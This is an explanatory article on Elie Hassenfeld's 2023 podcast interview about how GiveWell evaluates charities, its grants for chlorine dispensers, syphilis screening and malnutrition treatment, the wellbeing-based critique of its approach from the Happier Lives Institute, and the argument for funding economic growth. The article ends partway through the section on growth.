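# Elie Hassenfeld's 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast: GiveWell, its critics and longtermism

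## How GiveWell compares charities, and how its grants were changing

GiveWell is a charity evaluator. It studies health and poverty programmes in low-income countries and directs donors' money to the ones it estimates do the most to save or improve lives per dollar. Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky founded it in 2007, after they became frustrated trying to choose charities for their own giving. Hassenfeld left the hedge fund industry to start GiveWell and is now its chief executive.

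Rob Wiblin interviewed Hassenfeld for episode 153 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, which comes from an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. The transcript, Wiblin and Harris's *Elie Hassenfeld on two big-picture critiques of GiveWell's approach*, is dated 2 June 2023. In the first half, Hassenfeld discusses six recent grants and what GiveWell learned from them. In the second, he answers two objections to GiveWell's overall approach: that it should measure how happy people say they are, and that it should try to make poor countries' economies grow. The grants are relevant to these objections because much of his reply to both is that turning a good argument into a good grant is harder than the critics suppose.

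### Multiples of cash

GiveWell compares programmes such as malaria nets and cash payments by how much good they do per dollar. Its unit, 1x, is the good done by giving a dollar to a very poor person. A programme's multiple of cash is how many times as much good it does per dollar. At the time of the interview, GiveWell's funding bar, the lowest multiple at which it would normally fund a programme, was 10x.

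The bar depends on how much money GiveWell expects to have. In the autumn of 2021, with stock and cryptocurrency markets booming, GiveWell forecast large donations and expected a bar of 6x or 7x. When its forecasts fell, it raised the bar to 10x, though the programmes were no better or worse than before.

Wiblin asked why GiveWell spreads its money over so many organisations instead of giving everything to the best one. Hassenfeld answered that multiples fall as a programme expands. Vitamin A supplements can reach 50x or 60x in countries where many children lack the vitamin and many die young. The multiple is lower in countries where there is less deficiency or delivery costs more. Vitamin A and malaria nets are among GiveWell's top charities, the few programmes it recommends with high confidence. Once those programmes have all the money they can use at 10x or better, the next dollar might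 achieve only 8x or 9x, and a newer programme can beat that.

A multiple also depends on a value judgement. Some programmes prevent deaths and others raise incomes, so GiveWell needs exchange rates between the two, which it calls moral weights. Hassenfeld said there is no true answer for these weights, and he agreed that they are far from the most mature part of GiveWell's work. They strongly affect the results. On its page about cost-effectiveness, GiveWell counts doubling the yearly consumption of one person who lives on $2.15 a day as one unit of value, and its 1x benchmark buys about 0.003 units per dollar. A programme that prevents one death for $5,000 and does nothing else must deliver 150 units to reach 10x, so it meets that bar only if preventing a death is worth at least 150 of those doublings. Someone who valued it at 75 would score the same programme at 5x.

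The $5,000 is Hassenfeld's rough figure for what it costs to save a young child's life through the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out nets. The cost varies by place. He warned against treating any of these numbers as facts. He would pick a programme estimated at 9x over one at 11x if he believed the organisation behind the 9x programme would do a better job. The uncertainty in each estimate is much larger than the gap between them.

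In 2023 GiveWell was raising about $600 million a year with a staff of 60, about 35 of them researchers. About 75% of the money it directed went to top charities. The rest, more than $100 million a year, went to newer and less certain programmes, and this was the part of its work that was changing.

### Chlorine dispensers

In rural Kenya, Uganda and Malawi, a charity called Evidence Action installs tanks of liquid chlorine beside the springs and wells where people fetch water. People add a measured dose to their jerricans, and the chlorine kills germs on the way home. GiveWell looked at the programme in 2018 and turned it down. Randomised trials had shown that chlorine reduces diarrhoea, and from that reduction GiveWell estimated that child deaths would fall by about 3%. Hassenfeld remembered the resulting estimate as about three times as cost-effective as cash transfers, but when GiveWell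 announced its change of mind in 2022, it gave the old estimate as roughly equal to cash. Either figure was well below GiveWell's bar for funding.

The economist Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate, then took a different approach and counted deaths from all causes. A single trial was unlikely to show whether chlorine reduced deaths, because child deaths are rare even where the water is dirty. In the trials' comparison groups, about 1.7% of children died per year. If chlorine prevented 30% of deaths, a one-year trial with 1,000 children in each group would have about 17 deaths without chlorine and 12 with it, and a gap of five could easily be due to chance. Researchers had sized their trials to detect effects on diarrhoea, which is far more common.

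For *Water Treatment and Child Mortality* (2023), Kremer, Luby and colleagues asked the researchers behind 52 trials for their data and pooled the 15 trials that had usable death counts. In those trials, 170 of the 11,701 children whose families got water treatment died, compared with 339 of the 13,599 whose families did not. The pooled estimate was a reduction of about 30% in the odds of dying, though the data were consistent with reductions from 7% to 51%. Only three of the 15 trials showed a clear effect on their own.

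That is far more deaths than diarrhoea alone would account for, and Wiblin said he was suspicious. Hassenfeld offered two plausible explanations. Diarrhoea leaves a child malnourished and weak, and the child then dies of pneumonia or malaria. Clinics also record causes of death badly, so they may attribute a death that began with diarrhoea to a chest infection. GiveWell still did not simply accept the 30% figure. It kept only the trials closest to the dispenser programme and arrived at 14%, which its *Water Quality Interventions* describes as imprecise and not strongly evidenced. The statistical range ran from a 32% fall in deaths to a 10% rise. In *Evaluation of water treatment and child mortality*, Sharma, Waddington and Masset (2024) object to how Kremer's team conducted, reported and interpreted the pooled analysis.

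In January 2022 GiveWell recommended up to $64.7 million for the dispensers, partly because of better evidence and partly because its threshold was lower at the time. *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program*, GiveWell's write-up of the grant, put the estimate at 6x to 7x, when the bar was 8x and GiveWell would consider anything above 5x. That estimate would not have met the 10x bar given in the interview.

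Hassenfeld told Wiblin that even with a dispenser at the water point, only about half the people in these communities had chlorinated water. He cited this as a reminder of how hard the work is, and praised Evidence Action for collecting the data, since otherwise everyone would have assumed the figure was 100%.

The number was much too high. In late 2023, a separate GiveWell-funded study of child deaths in Kenya found far less chlorine in people's water than Evidence Action had reported. Evidence Action checked about 70 villages itself and confirmed the problem. GiveWell then paid a little over $900,000 for outsiders to survey Uganda and Malawi. Hassenfeld and his colleague Erin Crossett explained on GiveWell's podcast in February 2026 that fewer than 2 million people there were using the dispensers, compared with an earlier estimate of 5 million.

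Several small biases had added up, and Hassenfeld was firm that this was not fraud. Evidence Action's staff tested the water by matching a shade of pink to a colour wheel, and when they had to start photographing each test, the measured rate dropped by 20 percentage points. They also chose households from lists that the dispenser's local volunteer had helped draw up, which leaned towards people who used it. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* adds that about 30% of the dispensers in the survey had no chlorine, and that some families did not use full ones. Among households with access, use was about a third of the measured rate, closer to one in five than one in two.

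GiveWell stopped funding chlorine dispensers in Uganda and Malawi after estimating that a renewal would be about 2x, below its bar of 8x. It had already decided in 2024 to let the Kenyan funding lapse. Evidence Action is leaving Malawi and keeping 55% of its Ugandan operation. GiveWell was considering a dispenser pilot in northern Nigeria, where disease does far more damage and the same amount of chlorine could prevent more deaths.

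GiveWell's *Lookback* on the original grant, written before the Ugandan and Malawian results came in, had already cut the estimate from 7x to 5x. It concluded that GiveWell probably would not fund the grant again at full size, mainly because the bar for funding had risen. Crossett defends the decision given what GiveWell knew in 2022 but faults the oversight. Hassenfeld makes the more telling criticism that GiveWell should have paid for checks much sooner, since they cost less than 2% of the grant. The effect of clean water on deaths, which changed GiveWell's mind, also remains a major uncertainty. GiveWell's best guess is that the programme cut deaths among under-fives by 6%, with a likely range of 3% to 10%.

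### Syphilis screening in pregnancy

Syphilis in a pregnant woman can cause stillbirth, birth defects or the death of the newborn. Penicillin treats it easily, but many clinics in poor countries had no test for it. Then the World Health Organization approved a test that detects HIV and syphilis together. Many pregnant women already came in for an HIV test, so a clinic could swap one kit for the other. Evidence Action's *Syphilis-Free Start* puts the extra cost at 15 cents.

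In August 2020 GiveWell recommended $3.9 million for Evidence Action to help Liberia's health ministry make the swap. Evidence Action would help order the tests, train clinic staff, keep penicillin in stock and track the results. In this kind of grant, known as technical assistance, the donor pays for help with running a programme while the government and its other backers pay for most of the programme. A small grant can therefore shift a lot of spending, and the government may carry on alone afterwards. In July 2022 GiveWell added about $15 million for Zambia and Cameroon. Hassenfeld put the work at 10x to 30x, depending on the country.

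He also called it a bet. GiveWell could not learn from a trial whether the Liberian ministry would agree, whether it would then buy the tests, or whether nurses would use them. It talked to Evidence Action, debated internally and guessed. The first grant was about 1% of a year's giving, which he thought was a reasonable amount to spend to find out.

Wiblin asked why GiveWell didn't learn from the dozens of similar grants that other funders must have made. Hassenfeld thought this was a good question and was not sure GiveWell had done enough. But he had found it hard to learn from grants made by others. Around 2010, GiveWell had backed the charity VillageReach because vaccination rates had risen where it worked in Mozambique. Although only two or three years had passed, GiveWell could not establish why the rates had risen.

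So far the grant looks sound. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on Liberia gives a retrospective estimate of 12x, compared with 14x when the grant was made, and GiveWell would probably fund it again. The number of women tested each year rose from about 50,000 in 2021 to about 190,000 in 2024, faster than GiveWell had predicted. But the range for the 12x estimate is 3x to 18x, and two of the inputs are uncertain. About 90% of infected women seem to have received the right treatment in 2024, compared with the 52% GiveWell had expected, but the 90% figure comes from 101 patient charts, and the surveys in the previous two years covered 14 and 40. GiveWell also has to guess when Liberia would have adopted the tests without help, and its guess is four years later. Some of the errors GiveWell admits are surprisingly basic. The first budget left out inflation, which contributed to an unplanned $1.2 million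 top-up, and GiveWell hadn't spoken to anyone in Liberia before it made the grant.

A high multiple for technical assistance depends on other funders continuing to pay, and they may not. In Zambia, the American HIV programme PEPFAR had been helping to supply the tests. After the US froze foreign aid in early 2025, GiveWell set aside about $900,000 so that Evidence Action could buy tests itself if supplies ran short, according to GiveWell's *Syphilis Screening and Treatment in Pregnancy in Zambia Top-up grant* (2026).

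### Malnutrition treatment

In 2021 GiveWell gave $1 million to the Alliance for International Medical Action, which treats severely malnourished children in Niger. Treatment costs $100 to $200 per child, which covers high-calorie food, clinic staff and care for the infections these children often have. To rate the programme, GiveWell had to know how many of the children would die without treatment. There were no randomised trials, so the evidence came from studies from the 1970s to the 1990s, in which researchers measured groups of children and recorded which ones later died. A meta-analysis had combined those studies into a single ratio, the death risk of a severely malnourished child relative to that of a well-nourished one.

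On that ratio, the programmes looked very cost-effective. In November 2021 GiveWell thought it might find hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of them above its bar, and because so much money was at stake, it went back to the original studies. GiveWell had treated the ratio as if it held all year, but some studies had followed the children for perhaps a couple of months and others for a year, and the shorter the follow-up, the higher the ratio. A severely malnourished child is in most danger at first. Later the child may recover, and its survival starts to depend more on other things.

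For example, suppose malnourished children die at ten times the normal rate for two months and at the normal rate for the next ten. A study of the first two months would find a ratio of 10, but the ratio over the whole year is 2.5. Applying the 10 to the full year would give six times the actual number of extra deaths.

The reanalysis at one point cut the estimate to about 2x. GiveWell then found a mistake in the reanalysis, and the estimate settled at around 10x in chosen places with weak government treatment, a lot of malnutrition, high child mortality and enough people living close together. GiveWell has continued to fund malnutrition treatment. Its *2025 Metrics and Impact* (2026) lists the treatment among the programmes it supported beyond its top charities. That is weaker evidence than a lookback, since it reflects what GiveWell expects from the money rather than what happened to the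 children.

The interview covered the other three grants more briefly. In Kangaroo Mother Care, mothers hold underweight newborns against their skin for hours a day and breastfeed early. GiveWell paid for dedicated nurses and space for it in India because ordinary hospital staff leave soon after being trained. The grant's guessed cost-effectiveness was 13x. MiracleFeet corrects clubfoot, which affects about one birth in 1,000, mainly with plaster casts. GiveWell preferred it to other corrective treatments because it takes little time from surgeons whom other patients need. Vitamin A supplements cut child deaths by 20% to 25% in trials from 30 or 40 years ago, but had almost no effect in the largest trial, in India. Fewer children die today, so a new trial would have to be very large.

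### The money since 2023

In 2023, Hassenfeld thought GiveWell might grow to between $700 million and $900 million a year, or might stagnate. It shrank at first, and *GiveWell fundraising up 17% in 2024*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that it raised $355 million in 2023 and $415 million in 2024. It recovered in 2025, when it raised $616 million and directed $427 million. Only 29% of the money it directed went to the top charities, compared with the roughly 75% Hassenfeld had described. GiveWell says its research team has grown from 38 people to 85 in two years.

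Much larger sums are on the way, mostly from Coefficient Giving, which grew out of GiveWell, was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, and paid for the dispenser grant. In July 2026 it raised its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, which Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) called a one-off surge. Four months later it committed another $3.5 billion, bringing the total to $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028, $2 billion of it for malaria. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that Coefficient Giving expects many more donors to enter the field soon and wants to save lives now, while doing so is cheaper. Spending at this pace will take work. By the end of November, Coefficient Giving had funded only $373 million of GiveWell's grants for 2026,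 out of the $1 billion it had committed.

GiveWell lowers its funding bar when it has more money to give, and since May 2026 the bar has been 6x. It estimates that the change may add about $90 million in grants this year. Most of what it funds scores far higher. The average in 2025 was about 16x, according to GiveWell's review of that year's grants.

The meaning of 1x has also changed. It used to stand for the cash programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to poor households. GiveWell now thinks that programme is three to four times as good as it had believed. In November 2025, to keep old and new scores comparable, GiveWell stopped basing the benchmark on GiveDirectly's programme and defined it purely by the extra consumption that cash brings, at about the same value as before. The multiples still rank programmes against one another, but they no longer measure how much better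 a programme is than GiveDirectly's. By GiveWell's current figures, a programme that just clears the 6x bar does only 1.5 to 2 times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly, and the dispenser renewal, at 2x, would have done less good per dollar than GiveDirectly.

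## Should charities be judged by how happy people say they are?

The Happier Lives Institute, a small research group that the philosopher Michael Plant founded in 2019, thinks charity evaluators should measure happiness directly. In its view, health and money matter because they make people's lives go better, so evaluators should estimate how much better a charity makes people's lives. It would judge this by subjective wellbeing, which is how good people say their own lives are, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. A WELLBY is one point on that scale for one person for one year, so someone who goes from 5 to 6 and stays there for a year gains one. The institute wants to score every charity by how many WELLBYs it produces per dollar.

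The British government has included WELLBYs, which the Happier Lives Institute did not invent, in its official toolkit for judging policies since 2021. They appeal because survey answers could replace a lot of guesswork, including the guesses behind GiveWell's moral weights. In its published reply to the interview, the institute gives the example of an education programme, which might change someone's life in many ways. If a trial asks people about their wellbeing, researchers don't have to trace each change and guess what it is worth.

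Hassenfeld defended GiveWell's existing measures only mildly. He said that income and years of healthy life were just the two outcomes GiveWell had been able to use so far, and that he would like to add wellbeing. But he found wellbeing scores "squishier" than deaths, which are plain facts. Some donors would also say that the scores leave out part of what they value. He preferred to let donors choose, since GiveWell is "not trying to add value by being particularly good philosophically". He thought GiveWell's estimate of deaths from malnutrition might be very wrong, but he trusted it more than the moral weights because his colleagues had at least debated it many times.

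This warmth surprised the institute, because Plant had been raising the subject with GiveWell about once a year without interesting anyone. The institute's answer to the worry about squishiness is that you can simply ask people how happy they are, and that they skip this question less often than questions about income. That is a weak answer, because people's responses can be easy to give and still hard to interpret. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares two standard ways of asking people to rate their lives and finds that they rank countries differently, with no simple explanation. The problem is smaller within a randomised trial, where both groups answer the same question, but it matters again when an evaluator compares charities using results from different surveys in different countries.

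Wiblin raised a more practical difficulty, which is that wellbeing depends on income, health, family and much else, so any one programme has only a small influence on it. Curing someone's malaria may clearly change their iron levels but barely change how satisfied they say they are two months later. A trial needs four times as many people to detect an effect that is half as large relative to the ordinary differences between people. If a treatment moves iron levels by 0.4 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely people differ) and life satisfaction by 0.05, then by the usual standards a trial would need about 100 people in each group to detect the change in iron and about 6,400 to detect the change in satisfaction.

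Hassenfeld agreed, and thought this might be a reason to trust measures that are easier to work with. The institute calls the shortage of data its biggest challenge. It argues that with enough data a noisy measure is better than a biased one, because noise averages out. But it says that if a trial of 20,000 people showed a large gain in income and a trial of 100 showed a slight, very imprecise fall in wellbeing, it would mostly go with the income result. So in practice both organisations often rely on stand-ins for wellbeing.

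### StrongMinds

GiveWell and the institute disagreed about how much good is done by StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression in Uganda and Zambia and was the institute's top recommendation in 2023. Groups of five to ten women met a trained layperson for 90 minutes once or twice a week, for four to eight weeks, to talk about what set off their depression and how it affected their relationships. In 2022 the institute estimated that the treatment produced 77 WELLBYs per $1,000, compared with 8 for cash transfers from GiveDirectly. GiveWell reworked the estimate in March 2023 and got 17 for StrongMinds.

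Hassenfeld told Wiblin that the two organisations cared about the same thing but read the evidence differently, and he gave two examples. Women who have been through weeks of therapy may tell surveyors what they think the surveyors want to hear, and there is no placebo version of group therapy to compare with, so GiveWell multiplied the trial result by 0.8. It multiplied again by 0.75 because a growing charity can't supervise its programme as closely as researchers supervise a trial. In one malaria study, researchers went to people's houses at four in the morning to check that they were sleeping under their nets. The two cuts leave 60% of the original effect. Hassenfeld said the institute made neither cut, but admitted that he had little idea how big they should be, asking of the first, "Should it be 90%, should it be 10%?"

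These cuts explain less of the gap than he implied. GiveWell also cut the estimate because journals tend to publish favourable results, because it doubted that the benefits would last as long as the institute thought, and because a drop in depression may not raise life satisfaction by the same amount. The largest cut was to the estimated benefit to the women's families. The institute had assumed that each person in the household gained 53% as much as the woman, which multiplied the total benefit by 3.6. GiveWell assumed 15% and a smaller household, for a multiplier of 1.6, which removed more than half of the total benefit. The 53% came from three studies of families in which a child was seriously ill or had been in a road accident, and in one of them the parents had become more depressed. The institute accepted that error and lowered its figure to 38%.

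GiveWell's best guess was 2.3x cash, with a range of 0.4x to 7.5x. Its funding bar at the time was 10x. Hassenfeld's own guess was 1x to 2x, though he said some colleagues would double that.

The Happier Lives Institute objects to GiveWell's method, arguing that if a researcher applies enough of these "haircuts", the conclusion depends more on the researcher than on the evidence. Its *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023) puts GiveWell's total reduction at 83%. The institute regards about 5% of that reduction as clearly supported and 45% as plausible but of uncertain size. It disputes the rest, which is mostly the cut for families. On the concern that people give the answers they think surveyors want, it cites experiments in which surveyors hinted at the answer they expected and people's answers barely changed. GiveWell doubts that a hint could undo a belief formed over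 weeks of therapy.

The institute is right to be uneasy that nobody had measured these cuts well. But leaving a factor out means multiplying by 1, which is also a guess, and probably a worse one here, since flattering answers and weaker delivery would both make the real effect smaller than the trial result.

The institute has since lowered its estimate of the benefit per person to GiveWell's figure. It reviewed 84 trials of psychotherapy in low- and middle-income countries, added data from StrongMinds, and corrected for publication bias.

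| | The institute, 2022 | GiveWell, March 2023 | The institute, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per household member, relative to the woman treated | 53% | 15% | 16% |
| WELLBYs per person treated, with household | 13.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Cost per person treated | $170 | $105 | $45 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 | 40 |
| Compared with GiveDirectly's cash | about 10x | 2.3x | 5.3x |

The exact match at 1.8 is partly luck. Still, the Happier Lives Institute now uses almost the same figure for families as the one it resisted in 2023. StrongMinds looks better to it than to GiveWell mainly because treatment has become so cheap. (The 5.3x is a comparison with GiveDirectly's actual programme, so it can't be set against GiveWell's present 6x bar, which uses a different benchmark.)

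### The trial Hassenfeld was waiting for

Hassenfeld hoped a new trial of StrongMinds might be out by the time the interview aired, but it took another year. Baird, Ozler and colleagues (2024), in *Therapy, Mental Health, and Human Capital Accumulation among Adolescents in Uganda*, followed 1,919 girls aged 13 to 19 in and around Kampala who were at risk of moderate or severe depression. They randomly assigned 106 girls' clubs to three groups. One carried on as usual, one offered 14 weeks of group therapy, and one offered the therapy followed by a $69 cash payment.

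A year later, 18.4% of the girls in the ordinary clubs had little or no depression. Therapy raised that share by 5.4 percentage points, but the difference had disappeared about two and a half years after the therapy. Therapy did not reduce the share of girls with moderate or severe depression at any point. J-PAL's *The Impact of Group-based Therapy and Cash Transfers*, a summary from a research network that specialises in randomised trials, puts the cost at about $916 for each case of depression averted, more than researchers usually consider cost-effective.

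These effects are far smaller than either organisation had assumed. Both had started from an improvement of 0.8 standard deviations, which GiveWell cut to about 0.4 to allow for flattering answers, publication bias and scale. Right after the therapy, the girls' average depression score was less than 0.1 better than in the ordinary clubs, and a broader measure of distress was a little over 0.15 better. Only 56% of the girls in the therapy-only group went to any sessions. Even doubling the effects to allow for that would leave them below 0.4, so judged by this trial alone, GiveWell's cuts were too small.

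The institute gives the trial only 20% of the weight in its estimate, partly for good reasons. StrongMinds mostly treats adults, but in this trial young mentors with six days' training led groups of teenagers. The one-year survey took place at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. The institute also discounts the result because StrongMinds was working through a new partner organisation. That reason is weaker now that StrongMinds delivers 78% of its therapy through partners, mostly government health workers and teachers. Charities grow and cut costs partly by handing over delivery, and Hassenfeld expected quality to slip when they did. The trial's therapy cost about $48 for each girl invited, close to what StrongMinds now spends per patient. In mid-2025 StrongMinds was raising money for another trial, which should be more informative if it tests the programme as it runs today.

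A year on, girls who got the $69 in cash after therapy were 10 percentage points less likely to be nearly free of depression than girls who got therapy alone, and much of that gap remained at the end. This result helps the institute's wider case, because an evaluator who counted only income would have recorded the cash as a benefit. Baird and colleagues suspect the girls had plans for the money and were frustrated when the pandemic forced them to spend it on their families' basic needs.

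### What is it worth to save a hard life?

Comparing therapy with malaria nets also requires a neutral point, the score at which living is neither better nor worse for a person than not living. Each extra year of life is worth the person's score minus the neutral point. Wiblin used a neutral point of 3, which he said was a fairly typical answer when people are asked. Saving someone who will always be at 4 out of 10 is then worth 1 point a year, the same as permanently raising their score from 4 to 5. Hassenfeld recalled that GiveWell used 0.5, and its write-up confirms this. With that neutral point, saving the same person is worth 3.5 points a year, so saving lives looks much better compared with improving them.

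In the institute's 2022 figures, the value of malaria nets depends heavily on the neutral point. The institute assumed that averting a death costs $3,000 and gives the person 50 more years at an average score of 4.95, and it added about 6 WELLBYs per $1,000 for grief avoided and higher incomes. Nets then produce about 80 WELLBYs per $1,000 if the neutral point is 0.5, about 39 if it is 3, and only about 6 if it is 5. The institute now estimates that StrongMinds produces 40, so nets do about twice as well at a neutral point of 0.5 and about the same at 3. If GiveWell's estimate of 17 for StrongMinds is right, nets stay ahead until the neutral point passes 4.

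So Hassenfeld and the institute are each partly right. He thought such comparisons depended about 80% on how the evidence is read. That fits GiveWell's numbers, since GiveWell found that StrongMinds was 20% as cost-effective as nets by its usual method and 25% by wellbeing scores. On the institute's more favourable estimate of StrongMinds, philosophical assumptions can decide the comparison. Those assumptions include more than the neutral point. GiveWell assumes that death deprives people of the good years they would have had, while an older view, from Epicurus, holds that death is not bad for the person who dies, because nobody is left for it to be bad for. The institute estimates that the value of nets varies about tenfold across the range of reasonable views. It takes no position but says GiveWell has chosen the assumptions most favourable to saving lives.

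Hassenfeld objected that a higher neutral point implies that a very high proportion of people in poor countries would choose death over life. He found this so counterintuitive that he wanted to hear from the people themselves before believing it.

The strength of the objection depends on where the neutral point is set. If scores followed a bell curve with an average of 4.95 and the spread that GiveWell quotes for low-income countries, about half of people would score below 5, a fifth below 3 and 3% below 0.5. A neutral point of 5 therefore has the implication he disliked. With a neutral point of 3, the implication would apply to a large minority, which would not include Wiblin's example of someone at 4. A low score today also doesn't mean that someone wants to die, since people may expect life to improve or want to live for their children. Wiblin added that almost everyone, even in severe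 poverty, says life is worth continuing. Some philosophers discount this because evolution would have given us that attitude anyway, but Wiblin was inclined to take people at their word.

The little direct evidence there is favours Hassenfeld. A 2019 survey of poor people in Ghana and Kenya put the neutral point at about 0.56, close to GiveWell's figure, but only 70 people answered, and small surveys elsewhere have given 2 or 2.5. The Happier Lives Institute has not settled the question either. Its *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) says that 5 is arguably too high, because extending many people's lives would then count as a harm, that zero is arguably too low, because not even a life of constant agony could then be bad, and that anything in between is arguably arbitrary.

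Hassenfeld said he was "very suspicious of philosophising" that reaches a very counterintuitive conclusion and then acts on it, but he wanted GiveWell to stay open to conclusions that seem strange now and might not after more research. Wiblin suggested that if we learned people were less happy than we thought, we should shift towards improving lives over extending them. Hassenfeld agreed completely and credited the institute with making GiveWell think about it.

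### The deworming correction

The institute changed GiveWell's estimate for deworming. Treating children for intestinal worms seems to raise their incomes as adults, and GiveWell already multiplied part of that result by 0.1 because it found the evidence so strange. The data also showed the benefit fading over the years, but GiveWell had treated the fading as noise and assumed that the average effect would last. The institute argued that the fading might be real, and GiveWell assigned some probability to that. Hassenfeld said this lowered the estimate slightly, and that a few million dollars would have gone elsewhere if GiveWell had known sooner. He did not accept the institute's main conclusion, but GiveWell gave the institute a prize, and the episode helped prompt a contest for other critics.

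In follow-up work, the institute found no statistically significant long-term effect of deworming on wellbeing in the same studies GiveWell relies on. In its reply to the interview, the institute points out that GiveWell had said nothing about this work, and takes the silence as a sign that GiveWell is less committed to wellbeing than Hassenfeld sounded. That may be so, but the finding is hard to interpret because a small real benefit could easily fail to show up in wellbeing scores, for the reason Wiblin gave.

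### Where the two organisations stand now

The Happier Lives Institute is better known than it was in 2023 but still much smaller than GiveWell. It wrote a chapter comparing charities around the world for the 2025 *World Happiness Report*, and it advised the British Treasury on using wellbeing in policy decisions. According to its *2025 Annual Review* (2026), it opened a fund for donors in December 2025 and raised about $73,000 in the first month. Its top charities are StrongMinds and Friendship Bench, which both provide talk therapy.

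Neither of the Happier Lives Institute's two top picks has its highest score. The institute's *Charity evaluations* gives 105 WELLBYs per $1,000 to Pure Earth's campaign against lead exposure in Ghana and 66 to Taimaka, which treats malnourished children, but lists both one tier lower, as "promising". Friendship Bench, a top pick, gets 49. GiveWell also funds malnutrition treatment, so measuring wellbeing can still favour the kind of charity GiveWell supports. After outside reviewers pointed out inconsistencies in its work, the institute counted more of the benefit of malaria nets to people who would have survived anyway, and estimated that nets might be about as cost-effective as its top picks. It calls that estimate highly uncertain because there is no direct evidence on how childhood malaria affects wellbeing later in life.

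GiveWell has changed less than Hassenfeld hoped. He expected its moral weights to improve as it hired more people, and its research team has grown. Yet GiveWell (2025) calls its approach unsatisfactory, a collection of ad hoc projects without a clear rationale. GiveWell values averting the death of a five-year-old 134 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. It still lists subjective wellbeing as something it might add, and says it "deserves more study".

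GiveWell has put more effort into asking poor people what they would choose. Until 2019 its staff based the weights on their own values, and a child's death counted for 48. After the research firm IDinsight surveyed about 2,000 people in Ghana and Kenya, GiveWell raised that to 100. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes 2025 pilot surveys in Kenya and India. About a quarter of the Kenyan sample said that no number of cash payments to others could outweigh saving one more child. Those answers support GiveWell's emphasis on saving lives, but the institute thinks people can be wrong about what will make their lives better, and that their reports of how life is going are better evidence than their choices between imagined programmes.

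Hassenfeld had also hoped to offer options to donors with different values, and GiveWell has begun to do that for income. In a podcast recorded in June 2025, GiveWell described a lower funding bar for programmes that raise incomes, intended for donors who value extra income at twice GiveWell's standard weight.

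## Should GiveWell pursue economic growth instead of health?

Wiblin's second objection was that GiveWell is looking for the wrong kind of programme. Hundreds of millions of people in China have escaped poverty in the past 50 years, and medicine from charities had little to do with it. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for several decades. On this view, donors who want to help the poor should fund economic research, think tanks and campaigns for better policy to try to get other countries to grow like that.

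He took the argument from Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead's *Growth and the case against randomista development* (2020), a post for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Hillebrandt and Halstead use "randomista development" to mean backing only the programmes that randomised trials can test. They rely heavily on Lant Pritchett, a development economist then at Oxford.

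Their starting point is that income per person tracks almost everything else that makes lives go well. Across countries, it has a correlation of 0.96 with a broader measure of welfare that also covers life expectancy, leisure and inequality. South Korea went from about $1,000 a person to $32,500 in 60 years, and life expectancy in countries at the higher income is over 20 years longer. Better public health over a similar period added only about 8 years at a given income. Charity programmes explain little of the gap between rich and poor countries, since Danes are not richer than Ugandans because Denmark ran more deworming campaigns. When researchers asked 4,000 people in three Indian states how they had escaped poverty, three of them credited help from a charity. (Hillebrandt and Halstead admit that people may overlook help they can't see, such as iodine in their salt.)

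This makes a strong case that growth matters, but it doesn't show how much growth a donor can buy with a grant. Hillebrandt and Halstead tried to estimate that.

### The China calculation

Wiblin read out the passage that had struck him most. It assumes that the world has 40,000 economists who cost $150,000 each, or $6 billion in total. It puts the present value of China's faster growth from 1977 onwards at $14 trillion. If all the economists achieved in 50 years was a 4-percentage-point increase in the chance that China would change course, the expected benefit would be 4% of $14 trillion, or $560 billion.

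The $6 billion is the cost of economists for a single year. Wiblin's quotation skipped the sentences in which Hillebrandt and Halstead multiply it by 50, to get $300 billion. Dividing $560 billion by $300 billion gives a return of about $1.87 per dollar. Without the skipped sentences, a listener would naturally divide by $6 billion and conclude that economists repay their cost more than 90 times over.

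They compare this with the Graduation approach, which gives very poor families training, savings support and something they can earn a living from. It returns about $1.60 per dollar, so $300 billion would produce $480 billion. The economists do only 17% better, and would match Graduation if they had raised China's chances by 3.4 percentage points. Hillebrandt and Halstead roughly estimate that the Malaria Consortium, a charity GiveWell recommends, is three times as cost-effective as Graduation. To match the Malaria Consortium, economists would need to have raised China's chances by about 10 percentage points.

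They may well have done so. After Mao's death, Chinese officials invited foreign economists to advise them, and the calculation leaves out any effect economists had in other countries. But it averages over everything economists did in half a century, and a donor needs to know what one more grant would add. Hassenfeld made much the same point when he said that basic medical discoveries had also had huge effects, and that he didn't know how to use that to decide what to fund next. Hillebrandt and Halstead accept that the value of extra spending is still an open question.

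Pritchett has an example closer to a donor's decision. The Ford Foundation helped fund ICRIER, an Indian think tank, before India adopted reforms that he credits with $3.6 trillion in extra output. Suppose Ford's gift was $36 million and raised the chance of an effective think tank by 50 percentage points, and that such a think tank raised the chance of the reforms by 10 points. The expected benefit would be $180 billion, or 5,000 times the gift. With pessimistic increases of 10 points and 1 point, it would still be 100 times the gift.

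These probabilities are assumptions, and Pritchett chose a think tank in a country that went on to boom. A donor choosing in advance would also have backed think tanks in countries that didn't. Hillebrandt and Halstead combined his pessimistic figures with a more typical growth spurt and found growth work about as cost-effective as the Malaria Consortium. With the optimistic figures, growth work was almost 3,000 times as cost-effective as Graduation. The case for longtermist giving, which aims to improve the far future, also depends on multiplying an enormous benefit by a small and uncertain probability.

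### Hassenfeld's objections

Hassenfeld accepted that growth was important. His main doubt was whether economists agree on how to cause it. They share some basic principles, but he thought the track record was less clear than the critics suggest. As he understood it, free trade might explain less of Southeast Asia's success than people often assume. He also thought the evidence was still inconclusive on the Washington Consensus, the package of market reforms that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank urged on poor countries in the 1980s and 1990s. Hillebrandt and Halstead's own list of promising policies gives his doubt some support, since it includes both trade liberalisation in India and state protection of industry in South Korea.

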